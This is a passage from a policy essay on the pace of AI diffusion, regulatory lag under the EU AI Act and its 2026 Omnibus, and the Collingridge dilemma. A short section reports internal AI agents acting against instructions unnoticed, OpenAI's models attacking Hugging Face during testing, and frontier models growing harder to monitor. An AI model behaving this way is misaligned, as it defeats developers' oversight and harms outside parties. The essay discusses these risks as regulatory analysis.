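The pace looks faster when measured by revenue. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth has since slowed. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, an annual rate of a little under fivefold. Revenue is a rough measure of how widely AI is used, because a few software companies that run agents all day can spend more than thousands of firms with a handful of subscriptions each.

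### Whether slow diffusion leaves time

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that governments have time to regulate AI. It distinguishes inventing better models from building useful products, and both from the slower process in which people and organisations change how they work. The paper argues that AI affects society mostly through this last process, and that the speed of this change depends more on habits, training, regulation and trust than on what the newest model can do.

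Their historical example is electricity. Factories gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they reorganised their layout and work, which took decades. Hospitals, banks and other places where mistakes are dangerous adopt new technology more slowly still, partly because existing rules require it. Narayanan and Kapoor also warned against relying on headline adoption figures. In one survey from August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours. If effects arrive this gradually, regulators can watch them develop and correct mistakes, and have little reason to restrict models over harms nobody has seen yet.

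Kapoor and Narayanan restated the position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They now call AI transformative, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects, and they describe a "growing chasm" between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones. METR's November results and the flat profit figures fit this view well. Kapoor, Narayanan and Bommasani also think governments should act. They call for institutional reform and say the most neglected defence is societal resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it.

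AI may spread faster than electricity did. Factories had to buy motors and rebuild to use electricity, while people can use AI on computers and phones they already own. But even if diffusion takes five years instead of forty, Narayanan and Kapoor would still be right that AI spreads more slowly than its capabilities improve.

The more serious problem is that some harms don't depend on diffusion. A criminal group that wants to break into a hospital's network needs only one capable model, whether or not the hospital uses AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use AI too, and that automated searches for software flaws have tended to help defenders. That is true of large software companies, which can scan their own code before they release it. But the hospital still has to install the repair, and organisations that are slow to adopt AI are probably slow to install repairs too,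 which gives attackers more time.

Other harms can occur without a model being released. If a developer's own AI agents do much of its research, they may act against instructions in ways that staff fail to notice or cannot stop. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. Naam's figures suggest that internal agents are still unreliable on long tasks, which limits what they could do unsupervised. METR's figures suggest that this limit may not last, at least at Anthropic. Because this risk does not depend on how quickly customers adopt AI, a regulator that waits for signs of widespread use would learn nothing about it.

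Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore holds for harms that grow as more organisations adopt AI, but not for harms that a single user or company can cause. The table shows which speed determines how soon regulators must act on each of four kinds of harm.

| Harm | What has to happen first | Speed that sets the deadline | Time available, on 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour displacement | Many employers reorganise their work around AI | Diffusion | Probably years, but less in computing and publishing, where most firms already use AI |
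| Biased decisions | An employer, lender or public agency uses a system to judge people | Diffusion | The first people suffer as soon as one organisation starts; the total grows over years |
| Cyberattack | One capable attacker gets access to a strong enough model | Release | None after a general release; roughly three to seven months if developers hold closed models back and open-weight models catch up |
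| Loss of control | A developer trains a strong enough model and uses it internally | Capability | None once internal use begins, which may be months before release |

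## Regulatory lag and the EU AI Act

Regulatory lag is the time between the appearance of a capability or harm and the enforcement of a rule that covers it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the European Commission first used its powers over the makers of such models in August 2026, almost 45 months later. Negotiating and passing the AI Act took less than half of that time. The Act was in force for the rest, but lawmakers had set its duties to start later, and the power to enforce them later still.

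### The four parts of a lag

Recognition lasts until somebody with the power to act proposes a rule. Decision lasts from the proposal until the law enters into force, implementation from then until people have to obey it, and enforcement from then until an authority uses its powers. The lag is the sum of the four:

regulatory lag = recognition + decision + implementation + enforcement

A parliament that passes a bill in half the usual time therefore gains little if nobody enforces the law for years afterwards.

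Recognition is the hardest stage to assign a date to. The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexually explicit images took eleven months, counting from the Commission's investigation of X. But an app called DeepNude was already turning ordinary photographs of women into fake nudes in June 2019. The ban took almost seven and a half years from then, including about six and a half years before the Grok scandal pushed the EU to act.

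In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper about robots that run on AI, Liu (2026) treats a lag as over only when a response changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, or delivers money or other help. Public statements and early consultations don't count. Liu adds that a government can respond quickly to the systems it knows about and still be far behind if companies report only a small share of what they deploy.

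### How long rules usually take

The EU makes most of its laws through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission proposes a text, and the European Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, must agree on the same version. In the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, this took 20 months on average from proposal to signature, according to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*. Of the 415 laws counted, 86% passed at first reading, in 17 months on average. The rest needed a second reading and took 39 months on average. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) gives nearly the same averages for the previous term, 18 and 39 months.

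Urgent laws pull these averages down. Parliament used its urgent procedure for 61 bills, mostly about Brexit, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, and they took 1.7 months on average. Without them, the average is 24 months overall and 20 months for a first reading. The averages also leave out unfinished bills. The Commission proposed new rules on coordinating social security between member states in 2016, and the bill was still open in 2024, after the member states had twice rejected a provisional deal.

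In the United States, Congress usually passes a general statute, and a federal agency then writes the detailed rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, studied 16 such rules in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). They took about four years on average from start to finish, ranging from one year to almost fourteen. The sample does not represent all rules, and the agencies kept little data on how they spent the time. GAO found that workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, and that the slowest took 19.

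Many American legal scholars blame rulemaking procedure, as Marchant's book does. Their "ossification thesis" holds that since the mid-1970s the demands of courts, presidents and Congress have kept agencies from making necessary rules in a reasonable time. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) tested this on the rules that the Department of the Interior proposed between 1950 and 1990. If the thesis were right, the department should have produced fewer rules after 1975 and abandoned more of its proposals. But its output rose by more than half, and it completed 88% of its proposals, compared with 89% before.

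Rulemaking did slow down. Before 1976 the department finished about 90% of its successful proposals within a year. Afterwards it finished 65% in that time and needed about two years to reach 90%. But Yackee and Yackee conclude that the evidence for ossification is mixed and fairly weak, and other studies support that conclusion. Their earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered all active federal agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements might even speed rules up, at least at first. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a study of 150 environmental rules that found hardly any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

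Richard Pierce, a law professor who defends the thesis, replied that the Yackees had started measuring too late in the process and had studied the wrong rules. Courts expect a proposal to be nearly final when an agency publishes it, so most of the work comes earlier. The total is six to eight years in the few studies that include this work, according to Pierce's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2014). He also says that the thesis was always about controversial rules with large economic effects, and that most of the Interior Department's rules are neither controversial nor costly.

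The Yackees' own data partly support Pierce on this. After 1973 the department's wildlife service had to decide which species to protect, and these decisions often required complex scientific evidence and angered landowners or industry. The service finished fewer than 60% of its species-protection rules within a year of proposing them, compared with virtually all its other rules. A binding federal rule on frontier models would also depend on disputed science and affect very large companies, so four to eight years is a better guess than one or two. That doesn't include the time Congress would need to pass a statute first.

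Pierce's comparison with the past is less convincing. Pierce offers the Steamboat Act of 1852 as an example of what agencies could do before the courts supervised them. Under the Act, the steps needed to reduce boiler explosions took only five years, but that is longer than the average GAO found for modern rules.

### The AI Act's timetable

The Commission announced in a February 2020 white paper that it meant to regulate risky uses of AI, and it proposed the AI Act fourteen months later, in April 2021. Parliament and the Council reached a political deal in December 2023 and signed the Act in June 2024. The process took 38 months from proposal to signature, nearly twice the average for non-urgent laws that, like the AI Act, pass at first reading.

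The Act then came into effect in stages. The table gives the number of months since the Commission's proposal and since the launch of ChatGPT 19 months later.

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal | Months since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political deal | December 2023 | 32 | 12 |
| Entry into force | August 2024 | 39 | 20 |
| First eight bans apply | February 2025 | 45 | 26 |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 | 32 |
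| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 63 | 44 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | December 2027 | 79 | 60 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | August 2028 | 87 | 68 |

The first bans cover practices such as social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and building facial recognition databases from images collected indiscriminately online. These bans came first because they were the simplest to obey, since a company only had to stop a practice or not start it. Stand-alone high-risk systems include software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. Other high-risk systems are built into regulated products. AI that guides a surgical robot, for example, must also meet the safety rules for medical devices.

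The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but only for models released from then on. Makers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the cut-off, so the duties covered it. The models that ran ChatGPT when it alarmed European legislators are exempt until the 2027 deadline, by which time very few people will be using them.

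### How ChatGPT changed the bill

The Commission's bill sorted AI systems by purpose into four levels of risk, from banned to unregulated, and set the duties for each level. This works for software with a single purpose, such as reading X-rays. But the same language model can write poems and screen job applicants, so its maker cannot know which level applies.

The problem was visible before ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-3, an earlier language model that could do many tasks, in June 2020, ten months before the Commission proposed the Act. The member states had begun to fill the gap by 2022. The Council's position, which ministers adopted a week after ChatGPT's launch, would have applied some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems and left the Commission to work out the details later. After ChatGPT, the gap concerned ministers and newspapers as well as specialists. In June 2023 Parliament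 voted to put duties directly on the companies that make such models.

These duties nearly prevented agreement on the Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead. AI companies also lobbied to keep their models out of the Act, arguing that slowing the technology down was impossible or bad strategy, as Emborg described on Verfassungsblog that December.

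The compromise created two tiers of rules for general-purpose models. Every maker must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in the upper tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

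The EU reached a political deal on rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT twelve months after ChatGPT launched, although China had rules for generative AI services in force within nine. The EU could move this quickly because it was already negotiating an AI bill. If the Commission had started only after ChatGPT's launch, taken a year to draft a proposal and then needed the average 20 months to get it passed, the act would have been signed in July 2025, thirteen months later than it was. If passage had taken as long as the AI Act's actually did, the signing would have come in early 2027.

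The Act describes many of the duties only in general terms, so independent experts wrote a code of practice to make them usable. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. It was due in May 2025 and appeared in July, three weeks before the duties applied. Signing is voluntary but gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, according to Tech Policy Press. The company behind X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Most leading developers thus committed to a set of practices a year before anyone could fine them, which the table's dates don't show.

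### Why the technical standards were late

The duties for high-risk systems depend on technical standards. The Act requires, for example, that such a system reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which is too vague for an engineer to test. European product law usually solves this problem with standards that turn a general duty into measurements and procedures. If a company follows an official standard, authorities presume that its product complies.

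The Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for the AI Act in May 2023 and gave them until April 2025. They missed the deadline, partly because the request came seven months before the political deal, so the committees were writing standards for a law whose text was still changing. The committees also work by consensus among national delegations, and most of the experts are volunteers whose employers have an interest in the result.

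The standards were also hard to write because of their subject. Engineers have long agreed on how to measure whether a kettle can give someone an electric shock, but there is no such agreement on how to measure whether a hiring tool threatens a person's fundamental rights, and a standards committee is not an obvious place to settle the question. Without the standards, a small company faced an August 2026 deadline for duties it could interpret only with lawyers' help.

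### The Digital Omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law to amend the AI Act, mainly to postpone the high-risk duties. In the Commission's version, these would have started some months after the standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside products. Parliament and the Council dropped the link to the standards and used those two dates, which postponed the duties by sixteen and twelve months respectively.

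The Omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to signature, against an average of 20. Negotiators reached a deal on May 7, 2026, and Parliament approved it on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council followed on June 29. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, six days before the old deadline for the high-risk duties, which the law firm Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* described as "the very last minute".

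During those months, lawmakers also added a ban on "nudification" apps, bringing the number of practices the AI Act prohibits to nine. Parliament made the ban part of its negotiating position in March, and it was in the deal by May. Michael McNamara, who negotiated for Parliament, called it a key part of the mandate, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

This record shows that the EU can legislate quickly in some circumstances, and the European Parliament's report suggests that agreement is one of them. In 2023 the EU passed a law to speed up ammunition production for Ukraine in less than three months, and another on medicines for Northern Ireland in three and a half, with three votes against. The urgent laws were also narrow and often temporary. A ban on nudification apps is similar because it concerns one practice that few people will defend in public.

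The deadline probably did more to speed up the whole Omnibus than broad agreement did, because more than a third of the members who voted opposed it or abstained. If the negotiators had not finished by August 2, 2026, the high-risk duties would have applied without the standards. The AI Act's negotiators had no such deadline until the European elections of June 2024 came close, and they used all the time they had.

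Both of the EU's quick responses to new AI products, the rules for general-purpose models and the nudification ban, went into bills already under negotiation. How fast the EU reacts therefore depends largely on chance. A harm that appears a month after a bill closes may have to wait for the next one, which would take about two years to pass, judging by the averages, plus the time to draft it.

According to the European Parliament's report, the need to act quickly during the crises of 2019 to 2024 sometimes prevented full democratic scrutiny. The EU's treaties contain an emergency article that bypasses Parliament, and the Commission used it for 14 proposals between 2020 and 2023. It covers only temporary economic measures in exceptional situations, so the EU could not use it for a permanent law on AI.

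### Slow procedure and chosen delay

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, will apply 79 months after the Commission proposed them. The EU spent the first 39 months deciding on the law. The original Act then gave companies 24 months to prepare, and the Omnibus added another 16. Lawmakers therefore chose to add about half of the total wait after the EU had decided to regulate.

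A deliberate delay can be justified, because companies need time to change their products and authorities need time to hire staff. The late standards, which themselves result from slow procedure, are also a real problem, but they explain only why the Commission moved the dates. The Omnibus also eased requirements for certain categories of business, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

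The Commission's own explanatory memorandum for the proposal gives a broader motive, beginning with Europe's competitiveness and the need to lighten the burden of regulation. The Omnibus was one of ten such packages that followed a call by the heads of the EU's governments, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Others dealt with agriculture, defence and chemicals. European leaders had decided that the EU regulated too much in general, and the AI Act was one of many laws they revisited.

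In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. A Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause the next day. Four and a half months later, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties by up to sixteen months. This doesn't prove that the letter caused the proposal, because the standards had fallen further behind in the meantime, although they had already missed their April deadline when the Commission ruled out a pause.

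The signatories had also asked for a pause for general-purpose models, but the Omnibus did not change the duties for those models or when enforcement begins. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to read the Omnibus as a general pause in European AI regulation. The main beneficiaries were the many firms that make or use high-risk systems, not the largest developers, which would have been the most likely to gain if lobbying alone had set the terms.

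The effect of pressure from the US government is harder to trace, because European leaders had their own economic reasons for wanting lighter rules. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, nine months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. American pressure may matter more for enforcement, since most of the companies the Commission might fine under the AI Act are American. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump said the EU would pay "a very big price", Tech Policy Press reported.

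### The first use of the new powers

In the first year that the duties on general-purpose models applied, the AI Office could only receive information from companies and discuss how they complied. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes this process as very cooperative. Mätzler is a partner in a firm that represents model makers in the EU, and so saw the process from the companies' side.

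On August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler, the requests show that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. The Office also asked makers of models with systemic risk about their additional duties, and it opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on other companies' models. A company that ignores a request or answers it inaccurately risks a fine for that alone, according to Wilson Sonsini.

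*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

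Whether a request for information ends the lag under Liu's test is debatable, because it comes close to a formal review but does not yet change anyone's duties. If the lag ends only when a company has to alter a model or pay a fine, it had apparently not ended by late November 2026, four years after ChatGPT's launch. The Office has said it prefers to discuss compliance informally first and use its formal powers if that fails. Informal talks may get answers sooner than a legal fight would, and the Office has few enforcement staff, so it has to choose its cases.

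Some outsiders want the Commission to go further. In an open letter that Uuk describes, the think tank The Future Society, other groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to make sure the Commission follows up its questions. The next steps would be to evaluate models and, if necessary, impose fines or take models off the market. The signatories also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what companies report about themselves, and they asked the EU to build the capacity to check those reports. This reliance on self-reporting is a serious weakness. The Commission's questions about the number of incidents suggest that it did not have a full count of its own.

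### Too late or too early

On one reading of this history, the EU acted too late. Companies released several generations of increasingly capable models in Europe between ChatGPT's launch and August 2026, and the Commission could not have fined any of them under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The last year of that delay is the hardest to defend, because the duties already applied and most of the leading companies had promised to follow the code of practice. Giving the Commission its powers when the duties took effect would have added little to the companies' burden and would have let it send its first formal questions in 2025.

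On the other reading, the EU acted too early. The Commission wrote a bill around systems with a fixed purpose and had to accept new chapters when general-purpose models came to dominate the market. Lawmakers then set dates for the high-risk duties before anyone knew what compliance would involve. They amended the Act less than two years after it entered into force, before most of those duties had applied. Companies that prepared on time for the August 2026 deadline spent money sooner than they needed to, so those that ignored it were better off. More companies may delay preparing the next time the EU sets a deadline.

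The criticism that the Act came too early applies mostly to the high-risk duties, which still lacked standards as the original deadline approached. The criticism that it came too late applies mostly to the rules for general-purpose models, because the products were in use long before anyone could enforce rules on them. The early bill still helped there, because legislators could add the new chapters to it. The EU could have done better without a faster legislative procedure by starting when it did, giving the Commission its powers over model makers in August 2025, and setting the dates for high-risk systems only once the standards were nearly ready.

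## The Collingridge dilemma

The EU set some of its AI duties before anyone knew how to comply with them, and could enforce others only after the products were in wide use. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments face this problem with new technologies in general. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. Later the effects are obvious, but people depend on the technology and "control has become costly and slow".

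### Knowledge and power

The dilemma combines a problem of knowledge with a problem of power. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells one of Collingridge's own examples, the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time Collingridge wrote, everyone could see these effects, but roads, suburbs, refineries and jobs had grown up around the car. Changing one mature technology means changing many others that rely on it, a state Collingridge called entrenchment.

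Technologies also become entrenched for political reasons. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that tests the dilemma against several decades of experience, the benefits of an innovation are usually immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to come later and fall on many people. The technology's defenders therefore organise before its critics do.

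The Collingridge dilemma differs from the pacing problem, although Carvão and colleagues point out that slow lawmaking makes the dilemma worse. Even a parliament that could pass laws immediately would not have banned leaded petrol in 1908, because nobody sold it until the 1920s. By contrast, the American states that took so long to compensate injured workers knew both the problem and the remedy. Faster lawmaking helps a government act after harms become visible and before most people depend on the technology, but officials still can't know in advance what to look for.

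*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) objects that Collingridge identified a timing problem without explaining what causes the early ignorance. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds at least part of an explanation in his work. A technology's effects depend on which products companies make from it and how people change their behaviour around those products. At the start, those products and habits don't exist, so laboratory testing can't fully reveal those effects.

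### Decisions that are cheap to correct

Collingridge thought people would keep failing to predict the effects of new technologies, so he looked for ways to keep technology easy to change. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he assumed that people will always make mistakes and should make sure they can find and fix them. He called a decision "corrigible" if people can find and fix a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage. He considered making corrigible decisions equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open.

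*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) lists the features that Collingridge thought made a technology hard to correct: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Many small power stations are easier to correct than a few giant ones, although they lose the economies of scale. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle", in which planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, consumers use more because supply is plentiful, and the forecast of growth then seems to have been right.

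AI has some of these features. The largest data centres are expensive, take years to build and need their own grid connections, and companies build them for demand they expect but don't yet have. The models that run on them are much easier to change, since a developer can replace one overnight.

Collingridge admitted that flexibility costs money. Croy objects that nobody can estimate this cost early on. If it was impossible in 1908 to foresee air pollution from cars, it was also impossible to say what monitoring it would cost or how much to set aside for it. Collingridge answered that people can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without predicting what will go wrong.

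Each is partly right. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers more easily than it can recall published weights, whatever harm the model turns out to do. But deciding how much benefit to give up for this flexibility requires some idea of how likely and how serious the harm is. Croy adds that urgent work, such as the search for an AIDS treatment, can justify a less flexible approach.

### What an open option is worth

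In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that when a decision is irreversible and better information is on its way, it is worth giving up something to stay flexible. A government that spares a valley this year can still flood it for a dam next year, but it can't restore the valley once it has flooded it. Economists call the extra value of sparing the valley "option value".

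Suppose regulators face a new technology that has a 20% chance of being harmful, and the harm would be 100 if nobody did anything. Controlling it early costs 5 in each of two periods. After the first period, everyone learns whether it is harmful. Waiting until then to control it costs 60, because people have come to depend on it.

- A permanent early rule costs 5 + 5 = 10, whether or not the technology is harmful.
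- Waiting costs 0.2 × 60 = 12 on average.
- An early rule that legislators repeal if the technology proves harmless costs 5 + 0.2 × 5 = 6 on average.

Being able to repeal the rule is therefore worth 4, because it gives an 80% chance of saving 5. The table shows how the cost of waiting depends on the cost of late control.

| Cost of late control | Waiting | Permanent early rule | Reversible early rule |
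|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (late control is no better than the harm) | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| 60 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| 40 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| 30 | 6 | 10 | 6 |

Waiting is as good as the reversible rule if late control costs 30, and better if it costs less. If late control costs 40, a legislature that can pass only permanent rules should wait, while one that can repeal its mistakes should act early.

More generally, if *p* is the chance of harm, *c* the cost of early control per period and *L* the cost of late control, the reversible rule costs *c*(1 + *p*) and waiting costs *pL*. With the original numbers, the reversible rule costs less than waiting whenever *p* is above one in eleven, or about 9%. Collingridge would have rejected this calculation, because he denied that anyone can assign such probabilities to a new technology. But the probability matters only for deciding whether to act early. At the same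 cost per period, a reversible rule is never worse than a permanent one, whatever *p* is.

The example assumes that people learn whether the technology is harmful even while the rule is in force. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting, which takes only time, from learning by doing, which requires people to use the technology. If a ban prevents the use that would have shown the technology to be harmless, legislators never find out that they should repeal it, and the "reversible" rule leads to the same loss of 10 as the permanent one.

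Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore favour limiting how far a technology can expand in each period, with the regulator adjusting the limit as evidence comes in. They prove that in their model this gives the best guaranteed result for a regulator who doesn't know what a company is learning or how much of the harm to society it ignores. They don't specify where to set the limit or how to enforce it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) proposes a simpler version, in which the regulator can require a limited trial and use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

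### When a better technology should spread more slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, such as mass unemployment or widespread cyberattacks, and the damage grows with the technology's capability. Some sectors cannot switch back. For example, schools that have adopted chatbots may be unable to remove them even if the chatbots clearly harm learning.

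As long as no disaster happens, people become more confident that none will. If the initial probability is μ₀ and a disaster, if there is going to be one, arrives at a rate of λ a year, the probability after *t* years without one is

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

Acemoglu and Lensman's example starts with a 20% probability (μ₀) that the technology will eventually cause a disaster. If it will, the disaster arrives at a rate (λ) of 0.05 a year, an average wait of 20 years. The probability (μ) falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. A sector should adopt the technology once the gain from using it now exceeds μ × λ × η × the loss from being stuck with it after a disaster, where η is the chance of being unable to switch back.

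The best path is to adopt the new technology in the least dangerous sectors first and speed up later. In the example, half of the sectors can't switch back to the old technology, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and the old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%. The faster-growing technology should spread more slowly because its damage also grows faster, and because its long-run benefits are so large that a few years' delay hardly reduces them.

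Even within the model, this result holds only when a disaster would do more damage than the technology does good, and it applies mainly to the later stages of adoption. By the model's formula, the least dangerous sector should switch after about nine years with the faster technology and eighteen with the slower one.

Without regulation, companies switch to the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also switch in the wrong order, since a social media platform can profit from spreading disinformation that could be disastrous for a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

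They acknowledge that the model leaves out a lot. It assumes that people learn about the technology at the same rate however many sectors use it. Faster adoption might be better if rules could prevent misuse. Nobody knows the true parameter values, so the 40 and 60 years are illustrations, not forecasts. The model also has a single planner and no rival countries, and it treats a delayed benefit as a smaller one, which is wrong for a patient who dies before a new treatment arrives.

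In the model, damage comes only from sectors that have adopted the technology. That assumption is reasonable for AI in schools and workplaces but not for cyberattacks, which can hit victims that don't use AI at all. A government worried about cyberattacks therefore has to pay attention to the release of AI systems.

### Whether an AI release can be undone

How hard it is to control an AI model after deployment depends heavily on how the company releases it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it quickly, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Few earlier technologies were this easy to withdraw. But withdrawal doesn't undo what people have already done with the model. Once open-weight models have caught up, withdrawal also mostly hurts the closed model's paying customers, because attackers can use an open model instead.

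Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them. Websites can remove the files and cloud companies can refuse to run the model, which will discourage casual users, but anyone who has a copy can keep it. If the model turns out to be dangerous, late control may accomplish very little, as in the top row of the table.

Dependence is a separate obstacle, and it is stronger for AI in general than for any particular model. The developers in Vercel's data switch models so often that they could probably replace a banned one within days if a similar one remained available. Banning all AI coding tools would be far more disruptive for software companies that have reorganised their work around them. A regulator can therefore usually remove a single bad model with little disruption, even when it is too late to remove the whole technology.

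The history of the lie detector shows how an unreliable technology can become entrenched. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, an American police officer first tried his version on a real crime in 1921, and newspapers made it famous. A judge refused to accept its results in a murder trial the next year, but employers adopted it anyway. A 1983 government report found limited evidence that it worked and estimated that Americans took more than a million tests a year for hiring outside the federal government. Congress barred most private employers from using it in 1988. Control was still possible after 67 years, but by then many people had probably lost jobs because of a bad test. The essay argues that facial recognition is following the same path, with police forces buying systems that make far more errors for some groups than for others.

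### Whether the risks are unknown

Collingridge's claim that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early on applies only partly to AI. Developers often describe a model's dangers before they release it. Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos Preview without first releasing it to the public, and the purpose of the DeepNude app was obvious from its first day. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists indifference as a cause of harm alongside the Collingridge dilemma, because companies sometimes know that a product is dangerous and sell it anyway. Penalties might solve that problem, but further study does not.

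Naming a danger is still much easier than writing a good rule about it, because officials also need to know how likely the harm is, which models can cause it and which safeguards work. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that regulators do best when harm happens in a familiar way, even if the technology is new. They do worse when the harm depends on how people and institutions respond, or when a single name covers many different technologies, as the article says "AI" does.

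Some of AI's risks are easier to foresee than others. Criminals who use AI to break into computers exploit kinds of weakness that security experts already understand. Biologists likewise know a good deal about how a pathogen spreads, whoever designed it. But nobody can predict how growing up with chatbots will affect children's learning or friendships, because that depends on what millions of families and schools do.

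For many AI risks, governments face mainly one half of the dilemma. Cyberattacks and biological weapons are very hard to control late, but governments know enough to start early. They know less at the start about the effects of AI in schools, but they have more time, because those effects build up over years and authorities can change policy school by school. Loss of control over advanced AI is the hardest case, because researchers disagree about how likely it is and what it would look like, and correcting a mistake afterwards might be impossible.

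AI also changes too fast to be simply "early" or "late", since people already depend on today's models while nobody knows what next year's will do. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1872 that he feared how quickly machines were turning into something different, not any of the machines that already existed.

### How serious the dilemma is in practice

In its most extreme form, the dilemma implies that nobody can ever control a technology in time. *Social Control of Technological Risks* rejects this, because rich countries have greatly reduced pollution and accidents from many technologies. Regulators often won political fights after losing the early ones. For example, governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before making manufacturers clean them up. This worked, though it was slow and costly, as Collingridge predicted.

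Nuclear power, which Collingridge considered the clearest example of the dilemma, has also turned out safer than many people feared. By the article's figures, the Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon afterwards and will cause roughly 4,000 early deaths from cancer, while pollution from American coal power stations killed about 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Engineers could not calculate the risks of nuclear power precisely, but they could build several layers of protection into the small number of plants. Developers of closed models are few enough for a similar approach, but open-weight models have too many users for it.

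According to the article, catching up later works only if the harm is neither sudden nor irreversible. Smog clears when cars get cleaner, but later regulation can't undo an epidemic. The record of past regulation is therefore more reassuring about biased hiring software than about AI that helps someone make a biological weapon.

Early control has worked too. In the mid-1970s biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms while they assessed the risks. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, then held months of public hearings and in February 1977 adopted a binding law stricter than the federal guidelines. Issues in Science and Technology credits this process with building the trust that helped Cambridge become a centre of the biotechnology industry. The two universities would probably have attracted the industry anyway, but the early law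 didn't drive it away.

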